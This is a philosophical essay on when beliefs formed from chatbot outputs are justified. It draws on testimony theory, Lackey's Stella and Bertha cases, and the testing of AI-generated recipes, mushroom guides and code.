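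Freiman thinks that conversational AI is neither a testifier nor an instrument. It isn't a testifier because it lacks the necessary intentions and responsibility. Its answers aren't the group testimony of everyone who wrote the training text either, he argues, because those people didn't intend to testify through it. In his view, calling the program itself a collective knower would treat it as a person and draw attention away from the companies that are accountable for it. He rejects "instrument" because theories of instruments examine the user's senses and the device's mechanism but neglect the content of the output. For example, someone analyzing the green light on a phone charger would ask what causes it and whether it is reliable, but would not examine the proposition that the battery is full. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for cases where the source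 isn't human and the content is in natural language.

His objection to "instrument" seems overstated. If the charger played the words "battery full" instead of showing a light, its owner would test it the same way, by checking the battery. Language changes how many different messages a device can give, and so how much there is to test. Iizuka adds that Freiman only sketches the new category and does not explain when a technology-based belief would be justified.

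Iizuka proposes classifying these beliefs by how the recipient takes the output. Someone who accepts a chatbot's sentence at face value treats the chatbot as a testifier, while someone who infers something else from the sentence treats it as an instrument. People can also treat each other as instruments. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colors reversed and reports that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him for some time can correctly conclude from this that the sky is blue. Iizuka had a similar experience with ChatGPT, which kept translating the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with words for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A user who has noticed the pattern can substitute the right term. It would be rude to probe a person for quirks like this, but anyone can put slight variations of a question to a chatbot, and millions of users can share what they find.

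This is a good description of how experienced users handle a translation program. But a person can accept an output at face value without treating its source as a testifier. A nurse may take a digital thermometer's reading at face value because the hospital tested the device last month, without supposing that it is trying to tell her anything. A reader could likewise accept a chatbot's answer because the chatbot has a good record.

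Where the reader can only accept or ignore an answer, Iizuka offers a simple model of how much her judgment adds. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's statements that are true, and *b* the probability that the reader sorts a statement correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then the probability that a statement she believes is true is

P(true | believed) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

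With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, this is about 0.93. A reader who is good at spotting mistakes can thus form mostly true beliefs from a rather poor source. Her skill works like the passenger's evidence on the Welsh border. She starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 that a statement is true, and since she is nine times as likely to believe a true statement as a false one, she ends with odds of 13.5 to 1. Iizuka doesn't claim that actual readers are this good. When he wrote, nobody knew whether the signs that reveal a person's mistakes also reveal a chatbot's.

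### Relying on computations that nobody can follow

The hiker can see more or less how her compass works. Scientists who run a climate simulation cannot check the billions of steps that lead to its result, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that scientists may believe the results anyway. According to their theory, computational reliabilism, a belief in a simulation's result is justified if a reliable simulation produced it. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine made it by luck, and the drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works.

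Ordinary reliabilism requires nothing more, which would leave the scientists in the same position as Norman the clairvoyant, who is reliable but has no evidence of it. Durán and Formanek therefore also ask for reasons to think that the simulation is reliable. The strongest come from verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks the results against measurements. Validation closely resembles what the hiker did. Researchers quantify the model's error where they have data, extend the comparison to the conditions where they intend to use the model, and decide whether it is accurate enough for that use. They can also cite the past successes and failures of similar programs, and expert judgment, though Durán and Formanek consider expert judgment weak on its own.

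Another source of support is robustness, where several models with different structures give the same result. The differences matter because models that share a source of error can all give the same wrong result. Declination affects compasses from three manufacturers equally, so all three would point in the same wrong direction, and several chatbots that learned from the same websites could make the same mistake. Each method of checking also needs support of its own. Durán and Formanek accept this and admit that they can't say where the chain of support ends.

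Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think that the theory attaches reliability to the wrong thing. Computations don't form beliefs, so the process that has to be reliable includes the person who reads the result. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that it is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one reader and an unreliable one for another. They also argue that the required success rate should depend on the moral stakes. A police officer who sends the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory needs a high success rate, but she can't establish it herself because hundreds of developers may have contributed to the software. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users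 must depend on certification by others. Hikers similarly rely on mapmakers for the declination printed in a map's margin.

Success rates can mislead even when researchers measure them carefully. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026), which extends the theory to machine learning, discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result wasn't due to overfitting.

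Durán nevertheless judges the system unreliable. He argues that designers can raise a score through their choice of data and settings, and that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well despite being wrong about how they move. He wants evidence from scientific practice and the wider research community as well as technical performance. The same case can be made in terms of calibration, because Wu and Zhang's standard only recorded which photographs in one collection showed people whom courts had convicted or the police wanted. A network might match those labels very well and still be useless for telling whether a stranger is a criminal.

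### Where a chatbot differs from a compass

One objection is that compass readings are good evidence only because the people who make compasses want them to be accurate, so an aim at truth was involved after all. Crickets are a fairly good answer to this objection. The snowy tree cricket chirps faster in warm weather, and counting its chirps for 14 seconds and adding 40 gives a reasonable estimate of the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The American physicist Amos Dolbear published a formula of this kind in 1897. Nobody designed the cricket as a thermometer, and it chirps to attract a mate. Dolbear had to care about accuracy, but he had no part in producing the chirps.

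A maker's aim still helps a buyer who has no record of how well a compass has performed. She can reasonably assume that the factory tests its compasses, which is a version of Sosa's second route to trusting an instrument. Developers of language models also test their models, though they train them partly to please people.

Part of the dispute is about what a language model is for. The journal article *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) distinguishes several models of function, drawing on Larry Wright and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. For Wright, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A compass has the function of showing north because people make compasses for that purpose, even though the needle works by responding to magnetism. By the same reasoning, if developers keep a language model partly because its answers are correct,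 giving correct answers is part of its function, even though it works by predicting words. Houkes and Vermaas tie function to a plan for using an object and good reasons to think the plan will work. On their account, a chatbot may have one function for a student who wants dates and another for a songwriter who wants rhymes. Neither account makes having a function evidence of reliability, though, because a broken compass still has the function of showing north.

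A compass also has only one job, and it works by a law that physicists understand. This makes it easier to assess than a chatbot, whatever anyone intended. Users don't need to know the law, since European sailors steered by compasses from the twelfth century, some four hundred years before William Gilbert argued that the Earth is a magnet. They needed the compass's errors to follow a regular pattern. Because the declination is the same in every direction, the hiker could look at one church tower and correct every bearing in the district. A chatbot's mistake about the *Mona Lisa* is a poor guide to its next answer, and people also use chatbots to translate, summarize and write computer code. Testing a chatbot on 50 kinds of question, with 200 answers of each kind, would mean checking 10,000 answers, and starting again when the developer changed the model. A testing institute could do this,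 but few users could.

Finally, unlike a chatbot, a compass doesn't produce persuasive prose. This difference too mainly makes assessment harder, though it would raise a question of intent if a developer had made the prose persuasive in order to mislead. Among people, a fluent and detailed answer is some evidence of knowledge, because those who don't know tend to hesitate, but a chatbot can be equally fluent either way. Heersmink and colleagues describe how replies that appear word by word and use the word "I" encourage users to see a person behind them, which tends to increase trust. In Iizuka's model, this lowers *b*. If 60% of the chatbot's statements are true but the false ones are slightly more convincing, so that a reader sorts only 40% of the statements correctly, then just half of what she believes will be true, compared with 60% if she believed everything. Prose isn't necessary for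 this effect, since one word and a number misled the novice with the rescue robot.

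## A teacher who does not believe her lesson

A person can say something true while believing that it is false. Jennifer Lackey's 2008 book *Learning from Words* gives two cases of this, and Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* quotes the better-known one in full. Stella, a devout Christian, teaches fourth grade. She has believed since early childhood that God created human beings, so she thinks evolutionary theory is false. She admits that the scientific evidence against her view is overwhelming and that she holds it on faith alone. She doesn't think she should impose her religion on her pupils, and she thinks a teacher has a duty to present whatever the available evidence best supports. She therefore consults reliable library books, writes reliable notes and tells the class that modern-day *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Lackey thinks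 they now know this but Stella doesn't, because knowing something requires believing it.

Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her mistake one kind of animal for another in a fixed order. Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, describes the case with a numbered list of animals. Suppose the list begins with deer, horse and giraffe. When Bertha sees a deer she believes it is a horse, and when she sees a horse she believes it is a giraffe. Surgery on the lesion then shifts her statements one place in the opposite direction, so that when she thinks she has seen a horse she says "deer". The two shifts cancel:

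deer seen → horse believed → "deer" said.

Bertha misidentifies every animal she sees and lies about what she thinks it was, but her audience can still learn from her which animal she saw because her lies reverse her errors. If she misidentified animals 98% of the time and, independently, lied 98% of the time, about 96% of her reports would be true. If a doctor cured her lying but not her perception, about 2% of her sincere reports would be true.

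### Learning from beliefs or from words

Lackey criticizes what she calls the belief view of testimony, which holds that a speaker passes her belief to a hearer along with any justification or knowledge it carries. The philosopher Robert Audi, for example, holds that he can't give someone knowledge through testimony unless he has it himself. Lackey compares this view to a bucket brigade, in which nobody can pass on a full bucket without having one. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare a speaker without knowledge to a friend who offers to pay your bar tab but is as broke as you are.

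On Lackey's own statement view, hearers learn from a speaker's words, so her reliability as a speaker matters rather than her reliability as a believer. Stella speaks reliably about human origins even though her beliefs about them are unreliable. Someone else could have accurate beliefs but be an unreliable speaker because she habitually lies about them.

For Lackey, reliable words aren't enough. The hearer also needs positive reasons to accept them, must have no unanswered reasons for doubt (undefeated defeaters), and must be able to respond to such reasons. Lackey imagines Bill, who trusts Sue so compulsively that no evidence of deceit could make him doubt her. Sue, who is very reliable about whales, truthfully tells him that she saw an orca. Lackey denies that Bill learns this from her, since he would have believed her just as readily if he had known that no orcas lived nearby.

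Fred knows that Helen is trustworthy, and Helen tells him that a friend of hers is an expert on birds. The friend tells Fred something about albatrosses, but she is actually quite unreliable about birds. Lackey concludes that Fred's belief isn't justified, because good reasons aren't enough either. In a review of her book, also titled *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) objects that nobody would ordinarily call Fred unjustified. He also asks which process produced the belief, since "trust what this woman says about birds" is unreliable but "trust people on subjects for which Helen vouches" may be very reliable. This is the generality problem again, and Lackey's theory faces it too. Still, she requires both reliable words and evidence on the hearer's part, which comes close to requiring that the reliability be assessable.

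That evidence depends on the hearer's surroundings as well as her skill. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, describes Ella, a teenager whose friends rarely lie and look guilty when they do, so she can tell when they are lying. Then her family moves to a city where many of her classmates are practiced liars, and the same skill no longer protects her. Psychologists have generally found that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner. Fricker replies that people outside the laboratory also use what they know about the speaker's record, job and motives. Stella's pupils can reason this way too, because they know she is their teacher and has no obvious motive to deceive them about fossils.

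### What Stella and Bertha are trying to do

Stella is trying to say what the evidence best supports rather than what she thinks is true, and she thinks the evidence about human origins is misleading. But this aim connects her lesson to the facts almost as well as an aim at truth would. If new fossils overturned the accepted account of human ancestry, she would presumably rewrite her notes.

In Lackey's earlier version of the case, from 1999, Mrs. Smith, also a creationist, works at a Catholic school that requires its teachers to cover evolution and keep their own views private. She researches the subject carefully and follows the rule. Her lesson could match Stella's word for word. But if the school replaced evolution with creationism next year, Mrs. Smith might teach that just as carefully, whereas Stella would have a reason to refuse. If a teacher's aim is to teach the curriculum, her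 lesson is at best as reliable as the curriculum.

Audi turns this into a dilemma for Lackey. If the pupils rely only on the word of a teacher who would say whatever the school required, they don't acquire knowledge, because she could easily have told them something false. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only what is true, they do acquire knowledge, but it doesn't come entirely from her testimony. Audi is concerned with what counts as testimonial knowledge. A parent who only wants to know whether to believe the lesson can accept both halves of the dilemma and look into how the school chooses its curriculum.

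Bertha's aim is worse than having no aim at truth, because she wants people to believe what she takes to be false. One could object that the surgery makes her misspeak rather than lie, since in Faulkner's version she first decides what to talk about and the effect of the surgery then changes which animal she names. Either way, a wish to be accurate does not explain why she is right. Her surgeon may have planned the result, but a second accident that produced the same shift would have made her equally reliable. She is right because the presence of a deer makes her say "deer", much as warm weather makes a cricket chirp faster.

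So both women have aims. Stella's is a substitute for aiming at truth, and it has nearly the same effect. Bertha intends to say false things, but her brain reliably prevents her from doing so. Only Bertha's case shows that a speaker's words can be reliable when she isn't trying to get anything right.

### The critics of the two cases

Faulkner accepts that people could learn about animals from Bertha, but says they would be treating her as a thermometer, reasoning from her record to the truth of her next report. In his view, central cases of testimony involve people telling us what they believe, which Bertha never does. He concludes that Lackey has really defended a sophisticated form of the view of testimony usually traced to Hume. He may well be right about how to classify Lackey's theory, but a zookeeper who had checked 200 of Bertha's reports could rely on the next one either way.

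In *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015), Fricker argues against the emphasis on reliability. She holds that telling someone something means offering one's word for it, which only a speaker who knows it can properly do, and that a hearer who takes the speaker's word is committed to thinking that the speaker knows. If Fricker is right, Stella's pupils are mistaken in thinking that their teacher knows what she is telling them, even though the lesson is accurate. Lackey's short reply, *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015), maintains that reliability should remain the focus.

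*Unreliable Testimony* sets Lackey's cases aside, but Fricker argues there that a speaker who is right only by luck has "no goods to give" her hearer. This seems plausible for a lucky guess but much less so for Stella, whose lecture notes give her reliable information to pass on, even though she does not believe it.

Fricker also argues that hearers can sometimes gain knowledge when reliability is missing. Her example is Cyril, whose wife Maud often works late and tells him so. Occasionally she has been with her lover instead, and tells him the same story just as convincingly. Cyril has years of evidence that she is honest and no reason for suspicion. Fricker's intuition is that on the evenings when Maud really was at the office, Cyril comes to know it. Fricker compares him to someone who still gets their medicine, though only because the pharmacy happens to be open late that day.

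Suppose Maud tells this story on 20 evenings and it is true on 15 of them. Even if Cyril gains knowledge on those 15 evenings, the story is only 75% reliable, and he would want to know that before relying on it. Fricker herself calls attributions of knowledge a coarse, all-or-nothing snapshot of something that comes in degrees. The degrees are more useful for deciding how far to rely on a source.

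Zimmerman accepts that Stella's pupils learn from her, but doubts that her case has much bearing on ordinary life, because conscientious people who assert what they don't believe are rare, while liars, flatterers and schemers are common. A sensible listener will therefore usually reject a statement if he finds out that the speaker doesn't believe it. The speaker's disbelief is a real defeater, but other information can defeat it in turn. Suppose that of 100 people who say things they don't believe, 95 are liars or flatterers whose statements are true 30% of the time, and 5 resemble Stella and are right 95% of the time. A listener who learns only that the speaker disbelieves her own statement should expect it to be true about 33% of the time. If he then learns that she is a teacher working from good library notes, he can place her among the 5 and return his estimate to 95%.

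In another review called *Learning from Words*, Fraser objects that Stella is irrational because she deliberately ignores evidence that she can't answer. Anyone who realized this would have reason to doubt what she said, and Fraser thinks her pupils' failure to realize it shows only that hearers are fallible. Her irrationality would be a serious problem if her faith affected her notes, for instance by leading her to omit the fossils she found most awkward. Lackey stipulates that it doesn't, and a parent could check by comparing the notes with a textbook.

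### Truthful authors further up the chain

The best reply to the case of Stella is that someone else supplied the intent to tell the truth. Faulkner distinguishes the source of the children's belief, which is Stella, from the source of their knowledge, which is whoever knew the facts and passed them on. In Graham's phrase, knowledge "only skips a link". In Carter and Nickel's example, Rupert has laryngitis and a broken internet connection, so his eight-year-old son Ian telephones the provider and repeats the instructions aloud without understanding them. The instructions let Rupert fix the connection because someone at the call center knew what to do. Whoever wrote Stella's library books was trying to say what is true, and her lesson is accurate because the books are.

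Philosophers have responded by inventing chains in which nobody has the knowledge to begin with. Graham describes Mr. Jones, a creationist who understands the fossil record well because he has to teach it. On a field trip he finds a fossil, correctly works out that an extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells his pupils. No book mentions this fossil, and he doesn't believe his own conclusion. Tyler Burge answers that different people in the chain have different parts of the knowledge.

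Carter and Nickel go further. They imagine three physicists, funded by a religious foundation, who expect to show that a certain particle can't be observed, because its existence would contradict their faith. One of them observes it anyway and sends the result to *Nature*. The journal asks the other two to review the paper, and they replicate the result. Stella then teaches it to her high-school physics class. Neither she nor any of the physicists believes it, so if the pupils come to know that the particle exists, they are the first people who do.

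These cases are fairly strong evidence that nobody further up the chain has to believe what the pupils learn, but weaker evidence that nobody has to be trying to get it right. Like Stella, the three physicists follow the evidence even when it is unwelcome. They build sensitive equipment, publish a result they dislike and check one another's work. Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, considers a weaker requirement, that someone in the chain have access to a source of knowledge other than testimony, and argues that even this has a counterexample.

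No truthful author told Bertha about the deer, so her reports can't owe their reliability to someone else's intent to tell the truth. Such intent doesn't guarantee reliability either. From the 1920s until the mid-1950s, biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48. Their writers were trying to tell the truth, but a teacher who copied them faithfully would have been wrong every time. The mistake lasted thirty years, until better techniques allowed Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan to discover in 1955 that the number is 46.

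### What a language model inherits

A language model resembles Stella in that much of its training text comes from people who were trying to say what is true. But Stella chose her books because they were reliable, while a model's training text includes novels, advertisements and propaganda along with textbooks, even after developers have filtered it. A model also writes sentences that none of its sources contained. Burge's idea of dispersed knowledge helps somewhat here, but Mr. Jones combined his pieces of knowledge by sound reasoning, whereas a language model may combine a real author, a real journal and a likely year into a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Nobody vouched for that reference as a whole, even if truthful people supplied every part of it.

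Reynolds uses "derivative answerability" for the human correction that can survive in a model's output. A model that gives the number of human chromosomes as 46 has probably benefited from the recount of 1955, a benefit it would lose if its training text came mostly from the 1930s. A model doesn't acquire this correction just by copying people. Propaganda can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of a scientific literature, but propagandists revise their texts to please a party or move an audience, and a model trained on those texts inherits the effects.

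In Reynolds's words, a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It doesn't trust a speaker as a hearer does, or take responsibility for what it says as a speaker does. Stella has this standing even though she doesn't believe her lesson. A pupil can ask her where she read something, and she can correct a mistake the next morning.

Reynolds contrasts inherited correction with "live answerability", in which a new fact can change the current output. Bertha has this live connection. If a horse takes the deer's place, her next report changes, although she has never tried to tell the truth about either animal. By contrast, a model that works only from its training text draws on many truthful sources but has no live connection.

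Later training changes what the model inherits. Ratings from people make it more accurate only insofar as the raters have checked the facts. Scores from a proof checker or a software test are a better source because they don't depend on anyone's approval. Reynolds notes that even this checking ends when training does. A model that learned arithmetic from a checker can't verify a figure it produces later unless it has something to check it against.

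This leads to the prediction that a model without outside help will do well on subjects that many stable texts cover, and badly on recent events, obscure sources, local observations and exact quantities. It should also preserve general patterns better than particulars such as quotations, identification numbers and lists of authors. Errors compound in references. If a model gets each of four details right 90% of the time, independently, the complete reference will be right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Reynolds expects retrieval, in which the system looks up records before answering, to help particularly with these errors. Letting the model see images should help it recognize objects more than measure them.

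Some evidence fits the idea that a model can inherit a great deal. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, its predicted moves changed. Reynolds regards this as the strongest case for inheritance but an unusually easy one, because the sequence of moves completely determines the position. A medical textbook, by contrast, doesn't determine a particular patient's current blood pressure.

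Reynolds proposes a clinical experiment based on that difference. Researchers would ask a model some questions that can be answered from medical guidelines and others that require a current measurement or observation of a particular patient. They would then give the model retrieval, a measuring tool or both. Retrieval should mainly improve the answers that depend on guidelines, and the tool should mainly improve those that depend on measurements. If retrieval alone improved both kinds about equally, that would count against the theory.

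Another proposed test compares two programs that check a model's answers, one from the same family as the model and one trained separately. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each checker judges 90% of the answers correctly. The related checker might miss 80 of the model's errors and wrongly reject 20 correct answers, while the independent one might miss 10 errors and wrongly reject 90 correct answers. The independent checker would then catch 90 errors and the related one only 20. Reynolds predicts that checkers that share fewer of the model's errors will be more useful for correcting it, though their false alarms count against them.

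A third test would give one system a frozen copy of a record and another a live connection to it, then change the record and ask both again. Reynolds has not run any of these tests on real systems. So far the proposed statistical analysis has been applied only to simulated data, which can show whether the method works but not how language models behave. A simpler theory, based only on how much relevant information a system has, could also predict the clinical result. Reynolds accepts that the more complicated theory is justified only if it better predicts results for new combinations of tools and tasks, or is a better guide to which tool to add.

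## A recipe that is tested by cooking it

A recipe is mostly a list of instructions, and an instruction such as "bake for 40 minutes" is neither true nor false. The recipe succeeds if following it produces the dish in the title, and a cook can check this by making the dish. The check is the same whether the recipe came from a pastry chef who thinks it will work, one who thinks it won't, or a program that predicts words. Recipes are therefore the best case for the view that reliability is a property of outputs and how people use them.

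A recipe on paper also stays the same, unlike a chatbot that its developer keeps revising, so a cook who liked the result can make it again. She tests the recipe by cooking it, whereas Roxanne checked her fuel gauge by rereading it.

Cooks have tested AI recipes this way for several years. In 2022 the cooking site Tasty baked a chocolate cake from a recipe by GPT-3, an early language model. The cake came out fine but lost a blind tasting to a food writer's cake (Michigan Public, 2024). America's Test Kitchen tried a cookie recipe from ChatGPT. Souza, a baker quoted in another Michigan Public report (2024), thought the recipe was a good imitation of the one on the back of a Toll House packet and said the cookie looked "really average." Both tests judged the recipe by what it produced, so neither depended on whether a program can know what chocolate tastes like.

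Instructions can work even when the text around them contains a mistake. In the blog post *AI*, Bernstein (2025) describes asking the chatbot Claude why his focaccia, made with five parts flour to three parts water, wasn't puffy. He says it replied that his "63% hydration ratio" was too low and that he should try 70%. Three fifths is 60%, not 63%. Baking a loaf at 70% would test the advice but wouldn't reveal the wrong figure. Bernstein doubts it matters much if a chatbot makes things up about food, because it's "just dinner" and he knows enough to see what can't work, or will find out by baking it.

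### Recipe pages by cooks who don't exist

In *Baker beware*, the CNN reporter Goodman describes making chocolate acorns in late 2025 from a recipe she had found on Pinterest. The recipe gave the time as 45 minutes, but she stopped at 1 a.m., after about five hours, with trays of misshapen lumps. The instructions used large peanut-shaped cookies for the nuts and bite-size ones for the caps, but the small cookies were narrower than the ends of the large ones, so they couldn't overhang like an acorn's cap. The supposed author, "Anna Kelly", wrote that she had made the acorns at least twelve times. Goodman found no sign that Kelly was real, and an established food blogger told her that the site was almost certainly AI.

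Goodman discovered the failure when she cooked the recipe the same night. She could have noticed sooner, because the recipe had no ratings or comments and Anna Kelly's nephew called her Aunt Sarah. She noticed that the cookies were the wrong size, but assumed she had bought the wrong ones. A dish can fail because of the recipe or the cook, and a cook who trusts the recipe is likely to blame herself. Goodman is an experienced baker, so even someone who knows enough to see what can't work can evidently be fooled.

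Bad recipes can also stay online after they fail. Misled passengers trampled the false messages on the hillside, but a recipe page earns advertising money when someone reads it, before she has cooked anything. Raptive, a company that sells advertising for bloggers, told Goodman that sites make about $30 to $50 per 1,000 page views, and she suspects that she added to that income by scrolling up and down to find her mistake. *Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the startup Decrypt Ads found roughly 2,100 sites that appeared to publish AI recipes under the names of invented cooks.

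AI summaries can also introduce errors into a recipe that a cook has tested. The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025) describes a Christmas cake recipe by the blogger Eb Gargano. An AI-assembled version gave a baking time of three to four hours at 160°C for a 6-inch cake. An experienced baker would doubt that time, and a beginner who looked into the oven would probably take the cake out in time.

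### What tasting cannot test

Recipes also contain statements that are true or false, such as that a sauce keeps for three weeks or that a mushroom is edible. A cook can test some of these without eating anything. If a recipe gives a cooking time of 50 minutes for a chicken, a probe thermometer will show whether the thickest part has reached 74°C by then. But garlic stored in oil at room temperature can develop botulinum toxin, which has no taste or smell, so an excellent dinner made with garlic oil tonight doesn't show that the oil will be safe next week.

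In one real case, a chatbot called FungiFriend recommended sautéing in butter a mushroom that accumulates arsenic, according to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips*. The dish might have tasted good, but the recommendation wrongly implied that the mushroom was safe to eat, and a beginner could not have discovered the error by tasting the dish.

The best-known dangerous AI recipe came from a web tool by the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE that turned leftovers and a few pantry staples into recipes (PAK'nSAVE, *Savey Meal-bot*, 2023). Newshub (2023) reported that when the political commentator Liam Hehir entered ammonia and bleach, the tool gave him a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" and advised him to serve it chilled and "enjoy the refreshing fragrance". Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* said the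 mixture would create deadly chlorine gas, but Newshub correctly identified the gas as chloramine, which is also toxic.

The company's rules for blocking items that weren't ingredients failed. Hehir could see the problem before mixing anything, since he had entered bleach himself to test whether the tool would reject it. Someone entering leftover chicken was in much less danger, so the tool's failure rate depended heavily on what people entered. Anyone who did follow the recipe would have breathed the gas before tasting the result. The website warned that no human reviewed the recipes, and it offered no guarantee that they were fit to eat.

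The reader of a mushroom guide is much less able to protect herself. 404 Media's *‘Life or Death’* found books for beginners on Amazon that a detection program classed as mostly AI-written. Such programs make mistakes, but the books' authors were also hard to trace. One, "Dr. Kimberly Thorpe", had 37 books and claimed a doctorate from a university that had no record of her. Amazon removed three of the books after 404 Media asked about them. The article is evidence that nobody had checked these guides, but it doesn't trace any poisoning to them. Still, a beginner buys a guide because she can't tell the species apart, and the symptoms of death cap poisoning usually begin six hours or more after the meal. An expert can sometimes test a mushroom without eating it, by putting potassium hydroxide on the cap and watching for a color change.

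Mushroom poisonings have since risen in France. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reports 211 cases in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October 2026, against 74 a year earlier, and blames phone apps that identify mushrooms from photographs. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, says only that specialists suspect AI. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the number of poisonings varies a lot. KQED's *Foraging for Mushrooms?* (2026) reports about 50 poisonings in California last rainy season, four of them fatal, compared with roughly five poisonings in a usual year, and doesn't mention AI as a cause. A study that Leduc cites from *npj Science of Food* is better evidence against the apps, because even the best model it tested misidentified nearly 15% of mushrooms. The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* concludes that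 people shouldn't use these apps to decide what is edible.

The direction of an error also matters. The Hangzhou fact-checking service 杭州辟谣 compares two cases in *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU* (2026). A man in Zhejiang ended up in intensive care with kidney failure after an AI tool classified his wild mushrooms as safe. A woman in Hong Kong threw out a seafood dish after AI identified a small crab in it as highly poisonous. If the AI had been wrong about the crab, she would have lost only the dish.

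A false alarm does little harm to one household, but many together can overload a poison center. AFP's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026) reports that French poison centers have been overwhelmed since July, when Google introduced AI summaries in France. People call about yogurt one day out of date, and some say the AI frightened them and gave them the number. In Marseille, calls rose by 78% in July and August and more recently by 140%. The center has a single line, which doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote.

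### How many successes are enough

Suppose a recipe fails with probability *p* each time someone makes it. The probability that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate by finding the *p* that would make such a perfect record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% after 30 successes and no failures, and as high as 1% after 300. Excluding a hazard of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 successes, or a cake every day for 82 years. A recipe with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which might be zero.

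The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the cook notices and counts every failure, and that later uses resemble the trials. If her oven runs 20 degrees hot, all 30 cakes bake too hot, and the bound holds only for her kitchen. Comments under an online recipe are a poor substitute for trials, because people whose cake failed may not comment, and many commenters have changed the ingredients.

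PAK'nSAVE announced in March 2025 that its tool had created about 88,300 recipes. The company counted recipes created, not meals cooked, so the figure can't be used to bound the tool's rate of harmful recipes. If people had cooked every recipe and no one had been harmed, the upper bound would be about 1 in 29,000.

Testing one recipe is also different from testing its source. Baking a chatbot's brownie recipe 30 times reveals almost nothing about its next recipe. Carleton College's *Can AI Bake?* describes a contest that came closer to testing the source. The organizers put fourteen prompts through three AI tools, chose one recipe for each prompt and sent each recipe unedited to a different volunteer baker. Even fourteen successes would not have ruled out a failure rate as high as 19%, and the result would have applied only to recipes that someone had selected.

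This method fails for identifying mushrooms. An app that misidentifies 15% of mushrooms has a 20% chance of getting ten in a row right. Many of the mistakes will be harmless, so ten dinners without illness are even more likely. To exclude a 1% risk of death per meal, a forager would need to eat about 300 meals safely. If the risk were 1%, she would have a 95% chance of dying before she finished. Trials can serve as a test only when the person running them can tolerate a failure and will find out about it soon enough to stop.

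### What a careful author adds

Hardly anyone makes a recipe 30 times before serving it to guests. People rely instead on an author they know, whose care is evidence that the recipe works. Much of that evidence consists of trials that someone else has run, as with Gargano, whose recipes are a decade old and well tested. A careful author also drops the recipes that fail. A recipe without a real author can therefore seem to have lost most of its support. Care matters even more with mushrooms. Sigrid Jakob, president of the New York Mycological Society, told 404 Media that a human author may need years to research and write a book. A good guide includes what people learned from past poisonings, which readers could not safely find out for themselves.

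A cook who only wants to know whether the cake rises can easily make up for a missing author by trying the recipe once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the recipes on an anonymous site are sound and work 98% of the time, while the other 40% are broken and work 5% of the time. One successful cake is 19.6 times as likely from a sound recipe as from a broken one, so it raises the probability that the recipe is sound from 60% to about 97%. The 3/*n* bound is far more cautious because it ignores what recipes are usually like. But one success is almost no evidence that a recipe is free of a rare hazard, because a recipe that poisons one person in 10,000 will nearly always pass a single trial, just as a harmless one will.

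Claims of care are easy to write, as Anna Kelly's twelve batches and Dr. Thorpe's doctorate show. A real author may also have been careful about some things and not others. A baker who tests every cake for flavor may never have measured how long the filling keeps. The cook may also be reading a different recipe from the one the author tested. Gargano tested her Christmas cake, but there is no reason to think that anyone tested the version with the longer baking time. The blogger Adam Gallagher calls such combinations "Frankenstein recipes". On the other hand, a test kitchen that bakes a chatbot's cookies and publishes the results provides much of the evidence that a careful author would have provided.

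### Code that can be run

Computer code is like a recipe that a machine follows, and a developer can often run it thousands of times while an oven heats up. She can also run it on a copy of her data, so a program that deletes the wrong files does no lasting harm. She may be able to run 30,000 trials, but repeating the same calculation on the same input usually amounts to one trial. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It is right about every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing all 199 would reveal no error, but it is wrong about 2100. Unless she has a proof that a computer can check, her tests usually cover only a small part of the inputs the program may receive.

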